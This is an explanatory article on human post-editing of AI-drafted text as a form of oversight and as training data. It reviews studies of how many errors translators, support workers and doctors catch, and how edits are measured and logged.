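# Human post-editing of AI drafts as oversight and as training data

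## What is post-editing, and in what sense is it oversight?

Post-editing is the work of correcting a machine-written draft before anyone uses it. The term comes from translation, where people have corrected machine output for decades. Customer service workers, clinicians who answer patients' messages, and programmers now do the same work on drafts from large language models, though few of them would call it post-editing.

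In debates about AI, human oversight usually means that a person can see what a system is about to do and can change or stop it. A post-editor does this one draft at a time. To oversee the system as a whole, somebody also has to collect the corrections and notice what they have in common.

### The work in three trades

Translation has the most settled definitions of post-editing. ISO 18587, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017), sets requirements for the work and defines "post-edit" as "edit and correct machine translation output". The post-editor works with the source, the machine's output and the final translation. The source is essential because a mistranslated sentence can read well on its own.

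ISO distinguishes two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing aims at a product comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims at a text that readers can merely understand. The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and an annex covers the light level. "Light" and "full" describe the quality of the finished text, but Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, report from their work at the translation company Welocalize that people take them for amounts of editing. These people conclude that a good Spanish draft needs light post-editing and a poor Finnish one needs full post-editing. Yet a good draft may reach the full standard with very few edits, and a bad one may need rewriting before anyone can understand it. Nunziatini and Marg also found that definitions vary between translation companies, for instance on whether a light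 post-editor should correct spelling and grammar. An error that remains after light post-editing may therefore be one that the client agreed to accept.

ISO is revising the standard. The German standards body, DIN (2026), opened the draft for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, under a title that replaces "machine translation output" with "non-human translation output". The draft's contents list includes sections on generative AI and large language models. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an account of the revision for a translation trade association, reports that the two levels of post-editing remain but the customer's specifications now guide the choice between them. The scope statement in BSI's *BS ISO 18587*, the British entry for the same draft, still leaves out how the translation systems work. ISO's reason in 2017 was that the systems change too fast to standardise, so the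 standard's requirements apply to the people who correct the output.

In customer service the draft is usually a reply. Zendesk, a large vendor of customer service software, describes the routine in its help page *Using auto assist to solve tickets*. A language model processes the customer's message and places a suggested reply in the box where the support worker would otherwise type. The worker can approve the suggestion, edit it, or dismiss it and write something else. Whatever they send goes out under their own name.

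*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a call centre where other support workers corrected forms. An AI assistant filled in the record of each call, and the workers had to correct or delete most of its entries by hand. The address field was especially troublesome. The software used the address to derive a power supply unit, and later task assignments depended on that unit, so a wrong address could misdirect the job that followed.

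Programmers receive AI drafts in two forms. An inline suggestion appears at the cursor while the programmer types. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke, then perhaps renames a variable or fixes a reversed condition. An AI agent, software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, delivers a larger piece of work, often a change to several files. It usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared code. The programmer reads the changed lines, runs the tests, and then merges the code, repairs it by hand, or returns it to the agent with comments. Returning it also corrects the draft, but in that case the programmer gives instructions and the agent writes the new version.

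### What one edit does, and how approval differs

Suppose a shop's refunds take up to 30 days, and a model drafts this reply to a customer: "Your refund will arrive within 14 days". A support worker changes 14 to 30 and sends it. The edit corrected the text and stopped a false promise from reaching a customer who might have planned around the money. The difference between the draft and the sent reply also shows that the model got the refund period wrong.

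These effects do not always occur together. A worker who discards the draft and writes a new reply protects the customer just as well, but because the new reply is not a correction of it, it is harder to tell what was wrong with the draft. If a supervisor spots the 14 a day after the reply went out, the correction repairs the text and exposes the model's mistake, but it comes too late for the customer. The evidence about the model lasts only if someone stores the AI draft and the human-edited version together as an edit pair.

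Approving a draft leaves much weaker evidence than editing it. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*. A model produces a response Ỹ to a prompt, and an editor returns a validated answer Y. The edit indicator A is 1 if Y differs from Ỹ and 0 if the editor confirms the response unchanged. When A = 1, the interaction exposes a failure and yields corrected text for training. When A = 0, it may still help with audits or reinforce what the model already does reliably.

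The framework assumes that the editor is more capable than the process that wrote the draft. The editor may be a human expert, a stronger AI system, or the same model with more computation or better tools. Under that assumption, a confirmation (A = 0) means that the response was right. But a support worker with forty customers waiting may also confirm a draft after barely reading it, and the log entry would be identical. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this a real possibility wherever approval takes one click.

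Nor does every draft reach an editor. Mirrokni and colleagues treat the editor's time as a budget and ask which responses deserve it. If η(z) is the probability that the editor would change response z, and c(z) is the cost of having it checked, they prove that the best policy selects the response when

η(z) > α + β·c(z),

where α is a general threshold and β raises the bar for responses that are expensive to check. The policy can fail in two ways. The editor may spend time on responses that turn out to need no change, and responses that needed one may go unchecked. In a working system the second failure is invisible, since nobody learns what the editor would have done with a response that never arrived.

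Past approvals can also determine which actions people stop checking. In Zendesk's product, an administrator can pre-approve certain actions, which then run without a worker's approval. These are typically actions that only look something up, such as an order's shipping status, or that workers regularly accept. Most actions that change data, such as issuing a refund, still need approval. Frequent acceptance is a sensible reason to drop a check only if workers reviewed the actions before accepting them, but the record would look the same if they had clicked through without reviewing.

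*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools in which 17 expert tutors reviewed every message drafted by an AI mathematics tutor. They were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves. Of 3,617 drafts, the tutors approved 74.4% unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Few of the changes concerned facts. 44.3% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because the model kept asking probing questions after a pupil had lost patience, and 19.5% adjusted tone or persona. When the tutors went back over the edits after the trial, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. This result is reassuring, but the tutors rechecked only the edited messages, so they could not have found errors in the messages they had approved unchanged.

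### Measuring edits

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final version, usually divided by length. The refund draft has seven words. Changing 14 to 30 substitutes one of them, which gives 1/7, or 0.14. If another worker leaves the 14 alone and adds "Thanks for your patience", that inserts four words and gives 4/7, or 0.57. The second edit is four times as large as the first but leaves the error in place, so the customer still expects the money in two weeks.

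| What the worker does with the draft | Words changed | Edit distance | Serious error in the sent reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves it unchanged | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Adds "Thanks for your patience" | 4 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Changes 14 to 30 | 1 | 0.14 | No |
| Does both | 5 | 0.71 | No |

Edit distance measures how much text changed, but it is a poor guide to how much the change mattered. It also depends on conventions. Dividing by the length of the final version instead of the draft lowers the thank-you edit's score to 4/11, or 0.36. Counting characters instead of words lowers the date correction's score to two characters out of 38, or 0.05. The LearnLM Team's headline figure uses a character count. Tutors approved 76.4% of messages with "zero or minimal edits", where minimal means a change of one or two characters. In the tutors' chats, such changes were almost always to an emoji, so counting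 them as approvals did little harm. In a refund department, the same rule would count the change from 14 to 30 as an approval.

Two further measures are easy to confuse. The edit rate is the share of drafts that a person changes, which was 25.6% in the tutoring trial. The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that the editor corrects, and the errors left uncorrected are called remaining errors. If ten workers receive the refund draft, and six add only the thanks, one corrects only the number and three approve it unchanged, the edit rate is 70% and the catch rate is 10%. A team that edits most drafts can therefore still miss nearly every error. A low edit rate can also accompany a high catch rate, because good drafts need few changes.

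The catch rate is the most important figure for oversight and the hardest to obtain, because someone has to know which errors the draft contained. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, marked up the raw machine translation and counted 10 major and 17 minor errors. The 28 students corrected an average of 6.8 major errors, a catch rate of 68%. Yamada measured the amount of editing separately, with a text similarity score on which 0 means no change, and got 0.21. Neither measure can be calculated from the other. The 68% excludes minor errors, so it is not directly comparable with catch rates from studies that use a different threshold for which errors count.

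The other method is to plant errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 42 professional translators, inserted 13 critical errors into the machine's drafts, for example by negating a statement, inverting a number or corrupting an acronym. The researchers then know exactly what there is to find, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

### Three ways in which an edit goes unrecorded

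Most workplaces have no such apparatus, but they could collect the edits themselves. People who say these edits go unrecorded may mean any of three things.

Sometimes nobody stores the edit. Translators commonly work with a translation memory, which ISO defines as an electronic collection of source and target segment pairs. A post-edited sentence may or may not enter it, depending on the company and its clients. Even when it does, the memory pairs the source with the final translation and leaves out the machine's draft, so the pair doesn't show what the translator changed. Usage statistics often omit later edits too. For its suggested first replies, Zendesk counts a suggestion as accepted once the worker presses the Tab key, even if the worker then edits it, and the only other status is "Ignored". A worker who presses Tab and then changes a number in the reply from 14 to 30 is therefore recorded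 as having accepted the draft. For its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub counts an acceptance when the programmer applies the code to a file or inserts it at the cursor, even if the programmer rewrites it a minute later. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* nevertheless presents a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful.

An organisation may also store an edit without the reason for it. Sarti and colleagues recorded the start and end time of each document, every entry into and exit from a text box, and every keystroke, but even a record this detailed doesn't show why an editor made a change. The change from 14 to 30 could mean that the model misread the shop's policy, that nobody had given it the policy, or that the policy changed last week, and each of these calls for a different remedy. The LearnLM Team had to analyse its edits after the trial to sort them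 by motive. Zendesk's help page describes an optional feedback form, but it is for suggestions that the worker dismisses.

Finally, the record may exist but never reach the people who judge the model. In October 2025 a Zendesk customer complained on the company's forum that feedback from support workers went to Zendesk but was not visible to the customer's own administrators, who write the instructions and procedures that the assistant follows. Metzdorf (2025), in *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist*, described a workaround in which a home-made form sent the ticket number, a comment and a screenshot to a shared spreadsheet. A Zendesk product manager replied in January 2026 that making the feedback visible to administrators was in the backlog, and that event logs would soon show what the assistant had suggested, who had accepted it and what they had edited. On 5 February, Zendesk (2026)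 announced a first version that showed administrators the approved replies and who had approved each one. The announcement said more events would follow, but it did not list edits.

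## How many errors do translators catch when they post-edit?

In two studies that marked the errors in machine translations before and after editing, post-editors caught between 54% and 78% of the errors. One study was of students in Japan, and the other was of researchers and translators working into French. Most participants were not professional translators. There is less evidence on professionals, and even less on drafts from large language models.

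### Students and two generations of Google Translate

Yamada ran the same experiment twice, and the catch rate of 68% comes from the second run. In 2014, 43 students in Japan corrected a machine translation of a 486-word English Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Google's statistical system had produced the draft by assembling Japanese sentences from phrases found in earlier translations. In 2016 Google launched a system that generates sentences with a neural network, and its output usually reads much more smoothly. In June 2017 Yamada ran the same passage through the neural system and gave the output to 28 students with a similar level of English. These students were taking a practical translation course that spent two or three sessions on post-editing. They had a week to do the whole assignment at home and aimed at full post-editing.

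| | Statistical draft (43 students) | Neural draft (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate for major errors | 77.7% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest catch rate | 41% and 93% | 40% and 90% |

The neural draft led to better translations, with fewer than half as many major errors left in the average finished text, but the students caught a smaller share of its errors. They also did not find the work easier, even though the neural draft contained a third as many major errors as the earlier one. The 2014 group rated post-editing at 75% of the effort of translating from scratch and the 2017 group, which had the neural draft, at 79%, a difference small enough to be chance.

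The evidence for a drop in the catch rate is weaker than the evidence for a drop in errors left. It comes from a single text, and the neural draft had only ten major errors. If each student had corrected one more, the rate would have been 78% and the gap would have disappeared. Yamada describes the neural group's rate as poorer in the abstract, but lists it in the conclusion among the measures that did not differ significantly. The catch rate varied much more between students than between systems. In both groups the weakest editor caught about 40% of the major errors and the strongest at least 90%, so a client's risk depended heavily on who did the editing.

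Over half of the errors that students in the neural group failed to correct were in two of the passage's 26 segments. One tells how Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer after Apple's operating system had failed. The draft mistranslated this as Amelio moving to NeXT, as if to a new job. The Japanese sentence sounded natural, and a job change is plausible in a text about technology executives. Students edited this segment less than average, and most left the mistake alone. It accounted for 38% of all the errors they missed.

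In the other segment, Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer. In the draft, he "became a member" as an executive producer, which makes little sense. Students edited this segment more than average, but many replaced one wrong verb with another. Some wrote that Jobs had invested money, a reasonable guess since he did invest in the company behind the film. An edit log would show a correction here even though the translation was still wrong.

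An editor who misses an error may need to compare the draft with the source more closely, while one who notices it but can't fix it needs better English or a dictionary. Yamada suspects that the students' weak English caused both problems. They scored about 800 on TOEIC, a standard English test, and Yamada cites an estimate that neural systems of the time would have scored 900 or more.

Fluent errors are harder to see because the translation still reads naturally. The statistical draft contained untranslated words, broken syntax and wrong grammatical particles, which a reader of Japanese can spot without looking at the English. The neural draft had fewer of these, and the students had to check it for mistakes that were more like their own. When they translated other passages from scratch, 42% of their errors were distortions of meaning, which was also the most common kind of error in the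 neural draft.

However, the same two segments also produced the most missed errors in 2014, when the draft was much clumsier. The neural system removed errors elsewhere in the text, including in two segments that had given the first group trouble, but it left the difficult errors in these two rather than adding new ones. That alone can lower the catch rate, even if every editor works exactly as before.

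### Where the 85% figure comes from

Yamada measures the students against a "professional quality standard" of 85%, taken from Comparin and Mendes (2017), *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*. The students look poor by comparison, but nobody had set 85% as a standard, and it is not quite the share of errors caught.

Comparin and Mendes worked with Unbabel, a company that combines machine translation with human editing. They had Google's system translate English travel descriptions, customer service emails and other web content into Italian, and marked the errors before and after the first human edit. The count fell from 1,104 to 170, a reduction of 85%. The editors belonged to Unbabel's online community of translators, and some texts would go through further edits before a client saw them.

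Some of the 170 errors marked after editing were not among the original 1,104. Unbabel's annotation tool allowed only one error to be marked on any word or phrase, so a lesser error could be hidden until an editor removed a worse one. Terminology errors rose from none to 14 after editing, and Comparin and Mendes attribute increases of this kind to such hidden errors. Editors can also introduce errors. The true catch rate may therefore be higher or lower than 85%. This rate also counts minor errors, which Yamada's rates leave out.

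The breakdown by type is more useful than the total:

| Type of error | In the draft | After the first edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, mood or aspect | 101 | 3 | 97% |
| Word order | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Wrong choice of word | 165 | 37 | 78% |
| Capitalisation | 52 | 19 | 63% |
| Names | 19 | 15 | 21% |

Overall, fluency errors fell by 90% and accuracy errors by 77%. This fits Yamada's account, since Italian in the wrong order looks wrong even without the source text, but a wrong word may still fit its sentence. Capitalisation errors fit the account less well, because editors left more than a third of them even though anyone can see a misplaced capital. Comparin and Mendes suggest that people easily overlook small changes in the form of a word, and a wrongly capitalised letter may also be easy to miss. Editors probably also thought some of these errors were too trivial to fix.

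### Professionals at the European Commission

At the European Commission's translation service, a translator corrects the neural machine translation draft, and a second expert, the reviser, then corrects the result. Researchers can use the reviser's corrections to see which errors professional post-editors leave in the text. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) compared machine drafts from the German department with the post-edited and revised versions. Both post-editors and revisers mostly corrected errors in word choice.

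The reviser was also likely to correct a mistranslation, terminology error or stylistic error in a sentence where the post-editor had already corrected an error of the same type. Vardaro and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which the draft's wording pulls the post-editor towards a solution too close to the original mistake. Alternatively, some sentences may be hard to translate, so that both the machine and the post-editor get them wrong. Under either explanation, a reviser with limited time should pay extra attention to sentences that the post-editor has already corrected.

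This pattern cannot be converted into a catch rate. A reviser may change wording that was not wrong, and may miss some of the same errors as the first professional.

The same research group also ran an eye-tracking experiment with 30 of the Commission's translators. Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, compares them with 30 translation students who did the same task. Everyone saw 81 separate sentences, each with one error or none, and had unlimited time to correct any errors they found. An error affected how long people's eyes rested on a word when they first looked at it, and this effect was much the same at every level of translation competence.

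The differences appeared between that first look and the first keystroke of the correction. The more competent translators corrected the error quickly after a brief first look and slowly after a long one. Less competent participants did the opposite. Schaeffer infers that skill shows more in deliberate checking than in the first, largely automatic reaction to an error. However, the comparison covers reading and reaction times, not the share of errors corrected. The analysis of correction delays also leaves out missed errors, because they have no correction to time. Participants worked without a deadline on single sentences with at most one error, which is much easier than correcting a long document under time pressure.

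People who translate from scratch make errors too, so post-editing can still be a good way to translate even if editors miss some. In *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, Killman and Rodríguez-Castro had 26 translators both post-edit and translate English legal texts into Spanish. The post-edited translations were significantly better under a professional association's scoring criteria, and they took less time. A client choosing between the two methods needs this comparison more than the catch rate, which is useful for judging how far an editor can be relied on to stop a particular mistake.

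### Subject experts and translators on the same drafts

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, provide the most detailed recent count. They collected English abstracts of research papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and translated them into French with three commercial neural systems: DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. Sixteen NLP researchers edited translations of their own abstracts. The second group was four people from a university translation programme. The study calls them "Translators", although not all of them were translators. Both groups had to edit the text to the standard of a French-language journal.

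The study then examined 24 machine-translated abstracts that both groups had edited, and classified what each editor had done:

| What the editor did | NLP researchers | Translators' group |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error but left the text wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced correct text with an error | 33 | 26 |

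The first three rows give the catch rate. The researchers corrected 255 of 353 errors, or 72%, and the translators' group corrected 194 of 358, or 54%. (The totals differ slightly although the drafts were the same.) Most of the gap arises because the translators' group left nearly twice as many errors untouched. Failed repairs were about equally common in both groups.

The 54% catch rate comes from a group of only four people with varied backgrounds, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for professional translators in general. Every error that the annotators rated critical came from one text edited by one person. The researchers also had an unusual advantage, because they had written the papers and knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. Still, the result makes sense in such a technical field, since someone who doesn't know the accepted French term for a method has little reason to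 doubt a plausible one.

Many of the remaining errors were in terminology. The drafts contained between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. After editing, 1.6 remained in the researchers' versions and 2.6 in those from the translators' group. Wrong terms were the most common error in the researchers' finished texts and the second most common in the other group's. The translators' group had the most trouble with long noun phrases. English can string nouns together without showing how they relate, but a French translation usually has to make those relations explicit, and getting one wrong changes the meaning.

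Omissions were the third most common error in the researchers' texts, but were not among the ten most common errors of any of the three systems. The most likely explanation is that the researchers dropped content themselves while smoothing the French. They knew the papers well enough to do without it, but someone reading only the French abstract could not have known that anything was missing.

DeepL's drafts scored highest on a 100-point quality scale based on the number and severity of errors, but after editing, the Systran drafts scored 89.7 and the DeepL drafts 84.5. With 24 texts spread over three systems, this reversal could easily be chance.

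An automatic quality score would not have reflected most of the editors' improvements. On the 100-point scale, the drafts' average rose from 61.7 to 87.2 after the researchers edited them and to 77.9 after the translators' group did. COMET, a widely used program that estimates translation quality, showed an improvement of less than one point for either group, although it was run on a larger set of texts.

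### Edits to text that was already right

The last two rows of the table count changes to text that had nothing wrong with it. These changes make up 132 of the researchers' 417 edits (32%) and 75 of the 302 edits by the translators' group (25%). Most did no harm, but a quarter of the researchers' and about a third of those by the translators' group introduced an error.

Translators may change a correct translation because they prefer another word or want the text to sound like the rest of a client's website. Anyone who reads the edit log as a list of machine errors will count these changes as errors.

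In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) had ten in-house translators at a multinational insurance company correct documents translated from German into English, French and Italian. Half of each translated document came from a machine translation system trained on the company's own material, and the other half came from professional translators whom the company regularly hired. Fischer and Läubli told the ten that a machine had translated everything, and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but leave style alone.

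Across the three languages, the translators edited 28% of the machine segments and 24% of the human ones. The figures were 25% and 13% in English, and 38% and 28% in French. In Italian they edited human segments more often than machine segments (27% against 20%), though that difference may be due to chance. One translator commented that the neural system had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written.

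Some of the edits to the human translations may have been necessary, since the translators found wrong terminology in 5% to 11% of the human segments, depending on the language. For the three kinds of error they were asked to flag (terminology, omissions and typography), the human and machine segments did not differ significantly in any language. Mixing human and machine segments probably also led to some edits. In the French document, the human and the machine had used different terms for a sole proprietorship, and the translator who saw both asked for them to be made consistent.

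The deception may also have raised the number of edits, because people who believe a machine wrote a text may read it more suspiciously. Fischer and Läubli suggest testing the reverse by presenting machine output as human work. Even if the deception had this effect, a company whose translators edit 28% of machine-translated segments can't conclude that the machine got 28% of them wrong, because the translators might have made nearly as many edits to their colleagues' work.

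*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) supports the same conclusion without relying on deception about who wrote what. Human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in drafts that other people had written. They were slightly more likely to change segments that followed the source too literally, but the correlation was very weak, at 0.03. When language models edited human drafts, they rewrote between 87% and 99% of them. A change is therefore even weaker evidence of an error when software does the editing.

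The remedy is to count corrections and optional changes separately. Volkart, Girletti and colleagues did this in *Source or Target First?*, an experiment on whether translation students should read the source or the draft first. They measured the share of errors corrected and the number of optional changes per word. An editor who scores high on both is thorough but expensive, while one who makes many optional changes and corrects few errors provides little protection against errors despite all the editing.

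### Drafts from large language models

All the catch rates above come from older statistical or neural translation systems. There appears to be no published catch rate for professional translators working on drafts from large language models. Recent experiments with such drafts have mostly examined other things, such as how much effort the editing takes or how good the finished text is. In *Extending CREAMT*, for example, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) studied whether professional literary translators could save effort by editing language models' translations while preserving creativity and style.

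Yamada's results suggest that if language models make fewer visible mistakes, editors will catch a smaller share of errors overall, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be fluent ones. But professionals know their languages far better than Yamada's students did, and a better draft may leave them more time for each sentence, so the catch rate could rise or fall.

Sarti and colleagues planted errors to test whether highlighting suspect passages helps editors, and had annotators mark the errors in a sample of the texts before and after editing. They have released their data, code and editing interface, so another team could run the same kind of test on drafts from a current language model.

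## How many errors get past people who send AI-drafted replies?

In one experiment, 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients and missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. There appears to be no comparable count for commercial customer service, although economists have followed thousands of support workers using AI drafts.

Checking an AI-drafted reply is harder than checking a draft translation in one respect. A translator can compare the draft with the source text, but the message a support worker or doctor is answering may not contain the right answer. They may have to find it in a policy document or medical record, or work it out themselves.

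### Customer service

*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* is based on interviews with 13 call centre workers at Guangxi Power Grid, a Chinese electricity company. An AI assistant transcribed each call as it happened and drafted the record, including a description of what the customer wanted. Phone numbers came through in fragments, so workers typed them in themselves. The descriptions followed a wordy, generic template, so workers had to shorten them and reword them in the company's standard terms. One team leader with ten years' experience said typing a short description from scratch might have been quicker.

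The same team leader warned that if workers simply accepted the defaults, "there will be many errors". The assistant's entries often did not match the company's standards, and the transcript was unreliable. It confused words that sound alike, often failed with strong accents or Cantonese, and on a half-hour call might stop after the first 10 or 15 minutes. These workers could tell when an entry was wrong because they had just heard the customer speak. But people can't report errors they never noticed, and the researchers did not analyse any logs, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many wrong entries stayed in the records.

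Larger studies do have logs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used data on 5,172 support workers at a large business software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies during text chats, mostly from late 2020 onwards. Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The assistant's supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, so this figure too can include suggestions that workers corrected slightly.

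With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour. The share of chats in which the problem was resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed. Among the most skilled fifth of workers, both the resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these workers, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The most skilled workers followed more suggestions over time, as did their less skilled colleagues.

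In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that on an average worker's day, 22% of chats included an unedited suggestion and 7% an edited one. The share with unedited suggestions rose steadily over the trial's four weeks, while the share with edited ones stayed roughly level. It is unclear from the logs whether workers had learned which suggestions to trust or had stopped reading them closely.

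Customers gave slightly higher ratings to workers who had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The best workers again did worse, with ratings falling and repeat contacts rising in the top fifth. Ni and colleagues blame disrupted routines, because these workers spent longer away in other chats and kept customers waiting. The top workers also used the suggestions less than their colleagues and were more sceptical of them, which makes it less likely that they were letting bad suggestions through.

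Neither study measured how many suggestions were wrong or how many of the wrong ones workers corrected. There appears to be no published catch rate for commercial customer service.

Measures of service quality are a poor substitute for counting errors. Suppose that 2% of Alibaba's suggestions had given a false refund date, and that workers had caught none of the errors in suggestions they sent unedited. The false date would have reached about 0.4% of customers (2% of the 22% who received unedited suggestions). About 38% of customers came back within three days anyway, so even if every misinformed customer had come back, the figure would have risen to at most 38.4%, and few managers would have noticed. The rise would have been even smaller in practice, because customers expecting a refund within 14 days would have no reason to complain on the third day.

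### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave doctors drafts with known errors. Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure messaging service linked to their medical records. More than 100 health systems were already using generative AI to help staff with these messages, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a Medical Economics news report on the study.

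The 20 participants were primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. They reviewed and edited AI drafts of replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses for a child who had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

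On average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the child's ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

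Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits, and no more than 35% fixed the error. At most nine doctors left each draft unchanged, but at least 13 left the error in, so at least four edited the draft and missed the error.

Doctors also edit drafts for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some of them by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and a dominant form of editing was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. A doctor who has added the clinic's opening hours may feel that they have reviewed the draft. The doctors could also edit indirectly, by telling the model how to revise the draft. This took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, so a doctor who edits this way needs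 to check the new version as well.

In a survey after the task, 90% of Biro's participants said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although four of the 18 drafts were not. A hospital that asks its doctors whether the drafts are safe will therefore learn little about how many errors they miss.

The experiment was small, and a different set of four errors might have produced a very different catch rate. Doctors may also take less care with fictitious patients, or more care because researchers will read their answers. Everyone worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many doctors would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply. The one-third figure also isn't directly comparable with the 54% to 78% for translations, because those studies counted many errors in each text, some of them minor.

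Still, some of these errors were especially hard to see. The reply about stomach viruses may have been sensible advice for most children with an upset stomach, and a doctor who had only skimmed the parent's message would have seen nothing wrong with it. To catch the error, a doctor had to read the symptoms and form their own opinion before accepting the draft. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many correct drafts had also made the doctors less vigilant.

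### Whose judgement ends up in the reply?

*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that compared replies doctors wrote alone with AI drafts they had edited. The participants, in 2023, were six radiation oncologists (doctors who treat cancer with radiation) at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 100 cases, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. The six doctors first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they considered them fit to send.

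The doctors also judged that sending the draft unedited posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey it, much like two of the four faulty drafts in Biro's experiment. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, announced that 7% of the drafts were unsafe if left unedited and that 58% were acceptable as they stood. The 7% is a share of assessments rather than drafts, since two doctors assessed some of the drafts. It also describes a model from 2023, so it shouldn't be taken as the error rate of current systems.

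The more lasting result is that the edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts in length and content. Replies the doctors wrote on their own averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The mix in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but it differed sharply from what the doctors had written alone.

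Some of this is defensible, because busy doctors write short replies and may be glad to send an explanation they had no time to type. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. If a doctor would have asked a patient to come in and the edited reply leaves that out, the draft has changed the patient's care.

Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They compared types of content, so we can't tell from their comparison how many dangerous drafts the doctors fixed.

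The doctors also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. Cohen's kappa for the content of their replies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10 when they wrote without drafts and 0.52 when they edited them. This consistency is good for patients when the draft is right, but two doctors who start from the same wrong draft are more likely to make the same mistake. A second reviewer who also starts from the draft therefore adds less protection than one who reads the patient's message first.

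### How much editing do the drafts need?

In live use, health workers leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health workers at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that few clinicians in hospital pilots used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

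Two accounts of a July 2026 Dartmouth College study gave different impressions of whether AI drafts save work. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reported that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, a short item on an urgent-care journal's website, repeated the warning that editing might take longer than writing, but also reported that the best models cut expected editing by 25% to 26%.

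*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper behind these accounts, estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately. No clinician in the study edited a draft, and the paper did not measure editing time.

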